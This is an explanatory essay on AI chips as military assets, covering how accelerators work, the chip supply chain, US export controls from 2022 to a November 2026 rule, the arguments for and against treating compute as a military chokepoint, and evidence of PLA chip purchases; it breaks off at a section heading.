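# AI Chips as Military Assets: The Argument, the Evidence and What It Asks of Engineers and Suppliers

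## What are AI chips, who makes them, and how did they come under military controls?

An AI chip is a processor that carries out very many simple calculations at the same time, which is what artificial intelligence programs need. Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend are well-known examples, and engineers also call such chips accelerators. Companies use them to build and run chatbots, image generators and recommendation systems. Armed forces can use them too, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China for that reason. China had set out to replace imported chips with its own well before then: the industrial plan Made in China 2025, which dates from 2015, made this a goal, as CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* recounts. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

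### What an AI chip does

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by these numbers and adds up the results, one layer after another. Most of the multiplications within a layer do not depend on each other, so they can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores that work through varied instructions quickly. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia first sold for drawing video games, has thousands of small arithmetic units that all perform the same operation on different numbers. This design suits neural networks very well. GPUs are also well suited to simulating hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons, as CSIS points out, so they are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications.

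Training is the large one-off calculation that produces a model. Engineers feed the network a piece of text, measure how wrong its prediction was, adjust every parameter slightly to shrink the error, and repeat this for trillions of words. A common rule of thumb for the cost is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100, a chip from 2022, can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second on this kind of work. One of them would need roughly 2,900 years. Sixteen thousand of them would need a little over two months, provided that they really do work together, and this is where the links between chips come in. After each round of adjustments the chips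 have to exchange their results before any of them can go on, and with slow links they spend much of their time waiting.

Inference is running the finished model to get answers from it. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, though a popular service produces a great many answers. The bottleneck is often memory. At two bytes per parameter, the same model takes up 800 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the model must be split across at least ten chips. For each new token, the chips must read essentially all of the weights from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so ten of them, each reading its own share, take about 24 milliseconds per token, however fast their arithmetic is. Operators process many users' requests together so that each read serves all of them. Manufacturers speed up the reads with high-bandwidth memory, which consists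 of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor.

"Compute", the industry's word for the amount of calculation available, thus depends on the arithmetic, the memory and the links together. A government can limit someone else's compute by restricting any of the three.

### Who makes them

No single company or country makes an AI chip from start to finish. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 or more times before reaching the customer. Yet only a handful of firms matter in most stages of the process.

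An AI chip starts with a designer, which works out the circuit and owns the product but usually has no factory. Nvidia leads by a wide margin. AMD is its main American rival, Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres, and Huawei and Cambricon are the best-known Chinese designers. Some of Nvidia's lead comes from its software, CUDA, which programmers have built on for years. A customer who leaves Nvidia has to find new solutions to many problems that CUDA already solves. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* quotes an estimate by Fubon Securities that Nvidia had 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China in 2022, and CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* put American designs at over 90 per cent of the AI chips in Chinese data centres. Both figures describe the market that the American rules set out to cut off, not China's market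 now.

Chip designers depend on electronic design automation, the software that converts a plan into a layout of tens of billions of transistors. The three leading suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence, and Mentor Graphics, which belongs to Germany's Siemens but has most of its staff in the United States.

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan sell much of the other chipmaking equipment. By CSIS's count, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan together accounted for nearly 90 per cent of world sales of advanced chipmaking equipment in about 2023. Buyers still depend on the supplier after the sale, because the machines need spare parts and regular visits from the manufacturer's engineers.

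Fabrication is the stage with the least slack. Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia and AMD design, and most of the world's other leading-edge processors; Samsung and Intel are the only other firms near its level. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, began volume production of 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, about five years after Intel, and has since moved on to finer processes. (The nanometre figures are labels for successive generations of manufacturing, and a lower number means a newer one.)

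Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. A packaging firm mounts the processor and its memory stacks on a common base. TSMC does much of this packaging itself, and specialists such as Taiwan's ASE and America's Amkor also do this work. Firms such as Foxconn and Supermicro build the packaged chips into servers. Most users rent time on the chips from a cloud company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest of these outside China, and Alibaba and Tencent are prominent inside it.

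This concentration makes chips an unusually good target for an embargo. CSIS identifies four chokepoints that the United States dominated in 2022: AI chip designs, design software, manufacturing equipment, and the components inside that equipment. But the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each control a stage of the supply chain that the United States cannot replace quickly. After the 2022 rule, one American official acknowledged to Reuters that unilateral controls would "lose effectiveness over time" if other countries did not join.

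### Cold War precedents

Chips were used in weapons before they were used for AI. In the early 1960s, the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman II nuclear missile used most of the first integrated circuits that American firms produced. By the 1970s, the Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks and guns in Europe than NATO did. Harold Brown, Secretary of Defense from 1977, and William Perry, who ran the Pentagon's research, invested in sensors, guided weapons and the computing that connected them rather than trying to match those numbers. They reasoned that one accurate missile was worth many inaccurate ones. Strategists later named this the offset strategy.

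A military advantage in electronics lasts only while the other side lacks the same electronics. Starting in 1950, the United States and its allies ran an embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members met in Paris, agreed on lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, and left enforcement to each national government.

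A serious breach of export controls became public in 1987. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines in the early 1980s, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms maker, had supplied the controllers. The export papers described a simpler model that needed no special permission. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where they could cut propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter and harder to track. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress imposed sanctions on both suppliers.

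The episode is still the standard example of a commercial sale that did military harm. But Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines were running, and analysts have never agreed on how much the sale contributed. It is much harder to show what difference a product made than to show that it reached a military user, and the argument about AI chips has the same problem.

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is much weaker for this purpose. Russia is a member, every addition to the control list needs consensus and can take up to three years, and the founding document rules out action against any particular state. The United States therefore had to begin alone when it decided to act against China's chip industry.

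### How an export control works

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how go abroad. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons exports, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles exports of dual-use goods, including AI chips.

A company with a chip to sell works through the rules roughly as follows.

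1. It looks for the chip on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a technical description. The code and the destination country together settle whether the sale needs a licence.
2. It checks the buyer against the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence.
3. It considers what the buyer will do with the chip, because some uses, such as the development of nuclear weapons, trigger a licence requirement even for goods on no list.
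4. If the sale needs a licence, the company applies, and BIS decides under a published policy. Under "case-by-case review" the answer is open. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal.

American citizens and firms also need a licence to help with certain foreign activities, even if no American product is involved. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad, so a chip made in Taiwan is subject to American law if American technology or equipment was used to make it. Every advanced chip factory in the world uses American equipment, so the rule covers practically any advanced chip. No American ally has an equivalent, but China has built up similar powers since 2020, including a counterpart to the Entity List in October 2024.

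### The rule of 7 October 2022

For most of the preceding three decades, American policy had been to let companies sell chips freely to China and to refuse only particular buyers. Some weeks before October 2022, the Commerce Department wrote to Nvidia and AMD to restrict sales of their best AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October.

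Its central provision added two entries to the control list, one for high-performance chips and one for computers that contain them. A chip was covered if it had a processing score equivalent to at least 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data-exchange condition limited the rule to data-centre chips and excluded those that work alone, such as chips in games consoles. BIS took the speeds from the manufacturer's manual or brochure. Any sale of a covered chip to China now needed a licence, and applications faced a presumption of denial. In practice this was a ban, even for American companies that wanted the chips for their own data centres in China.

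The rest of the rule aimed to stop China from making the chips it could no longer buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted equipment for Chinese factories that made logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, and set comparable limits for two kinds of memory chip. It also restricted components that China could use to build such equipment itself. Americans needed a licence to support those factories. The rule widened the range of foreign-made goods that required a licence for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Chinese designers of high-end AI chips also lost access to foreign manufacturers such as TSMC. The measures took effect in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), which also announced a temporary licence to limit disruption to firms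 that used manufacturers in China to make chips for sale elsewhere.

BIS gave military reasons for the controls and also cited human rights. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China was also using supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other weapons, and using AI surveillance tools to track its own citizens. As support, the bureau cited its earlier listings of four organisations in 2015 over supercomputers believed to be used for nuclear explosive work, five more in 2019 with military ties in high-performance computing, and seven more in 2021 for supporting China's armed forces or its weapons programmes.

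Most of that record concerns supercomputers, and the military uses on the list differ enormously in how much computing they need. A year later the emphasis had moved. Rhodium Group's *All In* says the bureau's theory of harm in 2023 focused on data-centre chips that can power the most advanced AI models, which could then have military applications. This theory involves more steps between the chip and its military use than when a weapons laboratory runs a simulation.

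The United States banned a whole class of chips for all of China, though its concern was the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, because narrower controls had already failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but shell companies kept buying the chips, and the university later built new supercomputers that still used the banned Xeons, according to CSIS. Gregory C. Allen of CSIS, who supports the controls, argues that American firms generally obeyed the old rules but resellers inside China supplied the military anyway.

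The second reason is China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to make civilian technology available to the armed forces. A ban on named military users depends on the seller knowing who the user is. If a commercial cloud company or a university laboratory may also be working for the PLA, the seller often cannot know. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that military-civil fusion had made it harder for Americans who support Chinese chip factories to recognise restricted uses, so a rule that depended on their knowing about those uses had become less effective. The same reasoning applies readily to chip sales. To follow a rule based on the class of chip and the destination country, a seller needs only the chip's specifications and the delivery address.

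The Intel case is decent evidence that bans on named buyers can be evaded, but it concerns ordinary processors rather than AI chips, and it does not show that a country-wide ban is harder to evade. The broader rule also denies chips to every Chinese hospital and games company in order to keep them from the PLA. CSIS's *The Post-October 7 World* distinguishes the target, China's military AI, from the means, a restriction on chip technology in general. That restriction may also have served a wider wish to hold back China's economy. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said in December 2023 that America was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and chips and would not let it catch up, and she did not limit the remark to the military.

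### From the 2022 rule to November 2026

Companies can respond to a ban based on chip type and destination by changing either one. Nvidia lawfully changed the chip, making versions for China that fell just short of the limits. Changing the destination became a pressing issue later. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and many of the chips went into data centres that rented computing to Chinese companies. Lawyers call this remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Some chips may also have been physically shipped on to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China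 from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that American agencies are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese customers, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips, which means moving lawfully sold chips to a buyer or country that had no licence for them.

The main steps since 2022 run as follows.

- 17 October 2023: BIS replaced the link-speed condition with a measure of performance density and widened the licence requirement to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* sets out, after Nvidia had sold China chips that the bureau judged nearly as good for training.
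- 2 December 2024: BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List, restricted high-bandwidth memory and extended the foreign direct product rule again.
- 13 January 2025: in its last week the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licence requirement with tiers of countries, over Nvidia's objection, reported in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), that it "would do nothing to enhance US security".
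- April 2025: the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, the chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the 2023 limits, and Nvidia announced a charge of $5.5 billion.
- 13 May 2025: two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, BIS said that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, and it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.
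- July and August 2025: the administration reversed itself on the H20 and agreed to license sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.
- 15 January 2026: with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applications to sell China certain chips, including Nvidia's more powerful H200, moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, five weeks after President Trump had said he would allow H200 sales for a 25 per cent cut.
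- Around mid-2026: the Commerce Department said that it would enforce licence requirements for companies with headquarters in China even at their sites abroad, an opening that NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* traces to the May 2025 announcement.
- 16 November 2026: BIS released a rule, due to take effect on publication three days later, that extends the controls to large-scale remote access by Chinese companies anywhere in the world, adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the diffusion rule, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarises.

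## What is the argument that chips are a matter of military competition?

Several steps lie between the military uses of computing that BIS listed in 2022 and its ban on a whole class of chips for all of China:

1. AI gives a military advantage to the side that has more or better of it.
2. The best AI needs very large amounts of compute.
3. A few firms in the United States and allied countries make the chips, and rivals cannot soon copy them.
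4. Compute in civilian hands reaches the military.
5. Denying chips to a rival gains more security than it costs.

If all five hold, a chip sold to a rival country adds to that country's military strength, whoever the buyer is. A supplier cannot rule this out by checking that its customer is a hospital. On this argument, governments should stop such sales, and suppliers should comply and watch for resale.

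Some advocates argue that companies have duties too. Tarun Chhabra (2025), presenting the view of the American AI company Anthropic to a Senate committee, said that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first. He cited Anthropic's refusal to serve any company, anywhere in the world, whose majority owners are headquartered in China or another restricted region. The five premises support a policy for governments, but a firm's duty to turn down lawful business needs a further premise about what firms owe their country.

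### The case for each premise

The Pentagon believed in the military value of AI years before chatbots. In 2017 it started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video. According to CSIS, the department's existing computers were unsuited to the work, so the project bought large numbers of GPUs, and its budget eventually passed $250 million a year. That November, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan said at an Nvidia conference that the department "should not buy another weapons system without AI". But budgets and speeches show only what generals expected of AI. Clean comparisons between two forces that differed mainly in their AI are much harder to find.

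The link between compute and better AI has firmer support. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrates it with invented round numbers: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Each 20-point gain multiplies the training cost by ten, so the leading companies want enormous numbers of chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of GPUs used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites experts who think training runs could need millions by 2030. These figures are for large general-purpose models, and the program that guides a drone may need far less compute.

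American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* illustrates the concentration of supply with figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which attribute 96 per cent of the world's AI compute capacity at the end of 2025 to American firms (67 per cent to Nvidia, 18 to Google and 11 to Amazon). The figures count chips by designer, and Nvidia sells to customers in many countries, so they don't measure how much compute America owns. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that an analysis cited by Anthropic puts Huawei's total compute at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

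Copying the supply chain is slow because some of its machines are very hard to build. An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine contains over 100,000 parts and costs between $150 million and $400 million, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole*, and the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling them to China since 2019. But AEI also points out that while these machines are the best way to print advanced chips, factories can also use older deep ultraviolet machines. China therefore faces added expense and delay, and the argument depends heavily on how long that delay lasts.

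American officials cite China's policy of military-civil fusion as evidence that civilian technology flows to the military. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wrote in the magazine Foreign Affairs that in China there is "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", and that civilian breakthroughs flow directly into the national security enterprise. The policy alone is limited evidence for such a strong claim, because China's leaders adopted it to increase a flow they considered too small. Procurement records would be better evidence of how much civilian technology the military now gets.

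The last premise is a balance, and people who accept the other four still disagree about it. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018, described a choice between under-protection, which lets competitors have sensitive technology, and over-protection, which stifles innovation at home. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* offers no formula for balancing the two. An essay in Foreign Policy (2023) warned that broad restrictions could reduce American firms' dominance of the market, which the restrictions depend on. It added that a banned buyer could smuggle chips, rent them, or skip training by stealing a finished model or downloading an open one. (A stolen model still needs chips to run, so inference remains a constraint.) Other critics argue that continued sales keep a rival dependent on American technology.

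Supporters such as David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, reply that the lead will last only if American and allied policy preserves it. Feith calls compute China's principal chokepoint in AI. Allen of CSIS adds that the United States had no realistic chance of keeping the Chinese market by being generous, because China was already set on replacing American chips. He is right about China's intention, but a government that wants to replace imports may do so faster once its own companies have no alternative, and his point does not show how much faster.

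### Three versions of the argument

People who agree that chips are a matter of military competition often have different dangers in mind. In the direct-use version of the argument, the PLA runs the chips itself to simulate warheads, steer drones or sort intelligence. Most of the uses that BIS named in 2022 are of this kind. In the national-base version, chips improve a country's AI in general, including its models, engineers and cloud services, and its armed forces draw on these much as armies once drew on car factories. In the decisive-AI version, chips are the means of building AI so capable that it settles the balance of power.

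In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, so that by 2040 navies have capabilities that nobody had planned for. Missile submarines deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them, so a country that could find them all would change the nuclear balance without building any more warheads.

The three versions ask different things of the premises.

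| Premise | Direct use | National base | Decisive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives military advantage | In particular tasks | Across the armed forces | Enough to outweigh other kinds of power |
| The best AI needs large compute | Only matters if those tasks need the restricted chips | Needed, for training and for wide use | Needed in its strongest form: cleverer methods must not make up for missing chips |
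| Few makers, hard to copy | Needed, and small leaks do harm | Needed for many years | Needed during the critical period |
| Civilian compute reaches the military | Needed only where the military buys or rents through civilians | Carries most of the weight | The state need only be able to take over the winning system |
| Denial gains more than it costs | Modest gain, set against a ban on all civilian buyers | Gain builds up slowly, as do the costs | Enormous gain if the forecast is right, but a race has its own dangers |

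The two versions of the argument also differ in how much smuggling the controls can allow and still work. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, which Amodei estimates cost around $1 billion. He does not believe the controls were meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He argues that $1 billion of trade can stay hidden, but that $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder. Since he thinks decisive AI will take millions of chips, a ban that lets some through still serves his purpose. The same ban would do little to prevent direct military use, because a weapons laboratory could run a great many simulations on a few thousand chips.

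Time matters differently too. Amodei guesses that better methods cut the cost of reaching any given level of AI about fourfold a year. Suppose one country has k times less compute than another and both learn the same methods. The weaker one then reaches the stronger one's present level after roughly

t = ln k / ln 4 years.

With a tenth of the compute, the wait is about 1.7 years. With a twenty-fifth, the ratio between Huawei and Nvidia in the analysis Anthropic cites, it is about 2.3 years. These estimates are crude because they hold the weaker side's compute constant and leave out the many imported chips China owns besides Huawei's. Still, if the military task is fixed, such as recognising a tank, a chip ban on these assumptions delays it by a couple of years and then has no further effect. In the decisive-AI version of the argument, a couple of years could decide the outcome. Amodei sees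 at least a possibility that a temporary lead becomes durable, because AI systems can help make even smarter AI systems.

### Who made the argument

The argument's terms come from Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020) summarizes modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The triad is data, algorithms and computing power. *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs the same year, argues that policymakers had given most of their attention to data and algorithms, where China does well. They treated computing power as a boring commodity, though it was "a powerful point of leverage between nations". The essay also warns that talk of an AI arms race is often premature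 given the state of the technology.

Buchanan's case for focusing on compute was largely that governments can control it. They can count chips and stop them at a border, which they cannot easily do with data or ideas. He later worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. Looking back in late 2025 with Jordan Schneider, in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said that leadership in compute gives the United States time but not safety, and that the advantage is wasted without enough energy, enforcement and adoption inside government.

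The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) reported in 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they said they feared AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" in future conflicts, and they wrote that America must win the AI competition with China. They also worried about America's own chip supply, because a single plant 110 miles from China made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips.

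The commission wanted export controls both to keep sensitive goods out of the wrong hands and to slow competitors' efforts to build their own industries. It asked the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse China the best lithography machines as a rule and, according to Silicon UK's *US To Squeeze Chip Choke Points To Thwart China Ambitions*, to make it formal policy to hold China's chip industry two generations behind. Its proposal for AI chips themselves was surprisingly mild, with controls on particular uses and reporting requirements to prevent human rights violations. A countrywide ban on selling the chips to China came only with the BIS rule the following year.

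Three weeks before that rule, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, set a new goal for American policy. The United States had followed a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan said that advanced logic and memory chips were too fundamental for that, and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also argued from the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, that export controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces in battle.

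The Russian example concerns ordinary chips, which nearly every modern weapon contains, so it supports embargoes in general more than it supports the claims about AI. Sullivan's formula, a lead "as large as possible", sets no limit on the lead and does not tie its size to any military need. Officials therefore cannot use it to decide when a chip is old enough to sell, as they could with a two-generation rule.

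Amodei's January 2025 essay is the plainest public statement of the decisive-AI version of the argument. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" most likely in 2026 or 2027, and expected building it to take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He argued that if China could get that many chips, there would be two AI powers, and China might direct more of its talent and capital to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He wrote that his goal was to prevent military dominance, and that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

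Amodei's language had hardened by 2026. At Davos that January, he called selling American AI chips to China "a bit like selling nuclear weapons" to North Korea, as Harvey (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO*. According to Quartz, his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the same month, argued more broadly that the AI prize is too tempting for anyone in the race to slow down. In June, he grouped chip controls with measures that "preserve optionality", meaning they keep choices open until governments know more. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his larger proposal, a coalition of democracies that shares supply chains and denies them to adversaries.

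Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so a ban on chips for China helps its business, just as it hurts Nvidia's. These commercial interests don't make either company's position wrong. In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and said that democracies hold a substantial lead in it, but it also acknowledged that Chinese laboratories remained close to the frontier. It blamed this partly on smuggled chips and remote access to American compute. If that explanation is right, compute could still be the most important ingredient, and the problem is enforcement. The premise is harder to defend if the laboratories kept up mostly through better methods.

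### Chinese statements

Nobody in this dispute seems to doubt that chips matter, and Chinese experts stressed their strategic importance before Buchanan did. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Allen quotes, called chips the only physical basis of the AI industry and summed this up as "No chip, no AI". China's 2017 national AI strategy had already described AI as "a new focus of international competition".

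China objects to the American export controls. It challenged the 2022 controls at the World Trade Organization in December of that year, and its Commerce Ministry called the American measures of December 2024 economic coercion and said that the United States was stretching the idea of national security. Commentary in state media has gone beyond the controls. Keith Lamb (2022), writing in a personal capacity for the state broadcaster CGTN, responded to Sullivan by attributing a "Cold War mentality" to American strategy.

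The coercion charge concerns the controls' motive and breadth, so it could be true even if the first four premises are too. Sullivan's call for an open-ended lead gives the charge some support. Allen answers that the controls cover advanced versions of niche products, and that China's own drive to replace foreign chips comes closer to cutting economic ties than anything Biden did. Beijing has also adopted the reasoning it condemns. In October 2025 it announced case-by-case licensing for rare earths that foreign companies wanted for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses, then suspended the measure a few weeks later in a truce with Washington.

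### Is it an arms race?

Several scholars reject the military framing. In *The Frame Problem* (2019), Heather Roff argued that AI is a broad set of techniques, not a weapon, and that companies competing for customers and researchers are not arming. She feared that calling this competition an arms race could push states into one. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works on military technology, also rejected the term in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Political scientists define an arms race as rivals raising military spending unusually fast in response to each other, and he argued that military AI did not fit because it was a small part of defence budgets. He compared AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that armies adopt along with everyone else. His point about budgets dates from 2021 and would need to be checked against current spending.

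Neither argument refutes the case for controlling chips. Oil is also a general-purpose good, and countries have fought wars over it. Scharre's later book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), lists compute as one of the four fields on which countries compete in AI. But he and Roff do undermine the habit of treating every commercial AI advance in China as a military one. That habit relies on the national-base version of the argument and assumes its fourth premise.

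*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warns that describing AI development as a race can do harm whether or not the description is accurate. The language alone can make governments fearful and shut down talks that both sides need. A real race would tempt developers to cut corners on safety, and the winning state or company could gain dangerous power. The version of the argument that treats AI as decisive is most exposed to this objection because its advocates give both governments a strong reason to hurry by telling them that second place may be permanent.

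Jordan Schneider put roughly this to Amodei, who had himself warned about racing. Amodei said the two positions were not really opposed. He worried that if the United States and China were evenly matched, nothing would hold either of them back, whereas a clear lead would give the leader room to be careful. That works only if the leader uses that room. Sullivan, talking to the podcast host Nathan Labenz, described a more diplomatic answer, which is to "compete like hell" but manage the competition intensively so that it does not become a conflict. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but rejects an "aggressively adversarial framing" of the situation.

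### Compute as a stand-in for weapons

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, challenge the premise about compute on more technical grounds. They say American policymakers wrongly assume that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. Buchanan and others had argued that compute limits frontier research and that governments can control compute. In Gupta and Reddie's account, policymakers then made a different claim by treating compute as a measure of weapons risk. For instance, President Biden's 2023 executive order cited chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers, but its requirements applied to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

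Gupta and Reddie's best counterexamples come from weapons. Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers, and such a model does not need a huge cluster either. A dataset is far from a working missile, but the Ukrainian systems are in service. Gupta and Reddie think cheap AI of this kind threatens American forces more than a frontier language model does, because it lets a drone costing thousands of dollars destroy equipment worth millions.

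They also make the political argument that because nobody defined the harm the thresholds were meant to prevent, nobody had to show that it had gone away before relaxing them. When the Trump administration allowed H200 sales to China, the debate was about industry and competitiveness. The argument seems right, and it should trouble supporters of the controls at least as much as critics.

Gupta and Reddie would have regulators judge a system by what it can do instead of by its compute. They count AI as weaponised if someone intends it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it has the immediate capability to do so. Independent evaluators would continuously test, for example, whether a model can write a working cyberattack or recognise targets through a degraded sensor. Chipmakers would have to lend new hardware for testing before they got an export licence, and the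 results would set the thresholds.

The proposal also has problems. A chip has no model on it when it is sold, so a licensing officer can test what the chip makes possible but not what the buyer will do with it. The definition also covers intelligence analysis and logistics where these bring a military advantage, and large language models are good at both, so it may bring back much of what the proposal was meant to exclude. And if the tests showed that mid-range chips were enough for a dangerous task, the proposal would require the Commerce Department to change its thresholds at once, which could mean controlling far more ordinary hardware than now.

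Gupta and Reddie also cite DeepSeek, which they say trained a state-of-the-art model on chips that complied with the controls. Amodei instead argues that DeepSeek had a lot of good chips and used them well. Part of its reported stock was the H800, which was legal to sell until the October 2023 rule, and he suspects that smugglers supplied some of the rest. Gupta and Reddie say they do not think compute is irrelevant. Their evidence mainly weakens the direct-use version, and only for tasks that small models can handle. It barely affects the decisive-AI version, because its advocates never claimed that systems such as drones need a data centre to run.

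### Facts that would confirm or weaken the premises

1. **Military advantage.** Battles or realistic exercises in which the side with better AI wins against an otherwise similar force would support the premise. It would weaken if the outcome followed the number of drones and shells, or if both sides soon had equally good software.
2. **Need for compute.** The premise gains if performance on actual military tasks keeps rising with larger models. It loses if small models on unrestricted chips do as well, or if Chinese laboratories keep up with the frontier over several years on a reliably counted, much smaller stock of chips.
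3. **Few makers.** The things to watch are how many AI chips Huawei and its suppliers produce, what share of them work, and whether China can build its own lithography machines. Output that stays at a few per cent of Nvidia's would bear the premise out.
4. **Flow to the military.** Contracts, rental records and captured equipment can show PLA units using commercial chips, clouds and models. If the PLA relied mostly on separate systems of its own, or was slow to adopt what Chinese companies offered, the national-base version would lose much of its force.
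5. **Gains and costs.** Supporters would need to point to a Chinese military system that arrived late, or worked worse, for lack of chips. Against that go lost sales, faster Chinese substitution, strained alliances and any added risk of conflict. The evidence here will always be the weakest, because nobody can observe the China that went on buying freely after 2022.

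## Does the Chinese military buy American AI chips?

PLA units have asked for American AI chips by name hundreds of times, and some have awarded contracts for them. The number of chips that arrived is much less certain. Almost all the public evidence comes from the PLA's own tenders, in which a unit posts a request with a specification, suppliers bid, and the unit may later post the winner's name and the price. Units had little reason to hide these requests, because American export law restricts the seller. *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*, from Tom's Hardware, points out that buying and using the chips was not illegal in China.

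### The procurement studies

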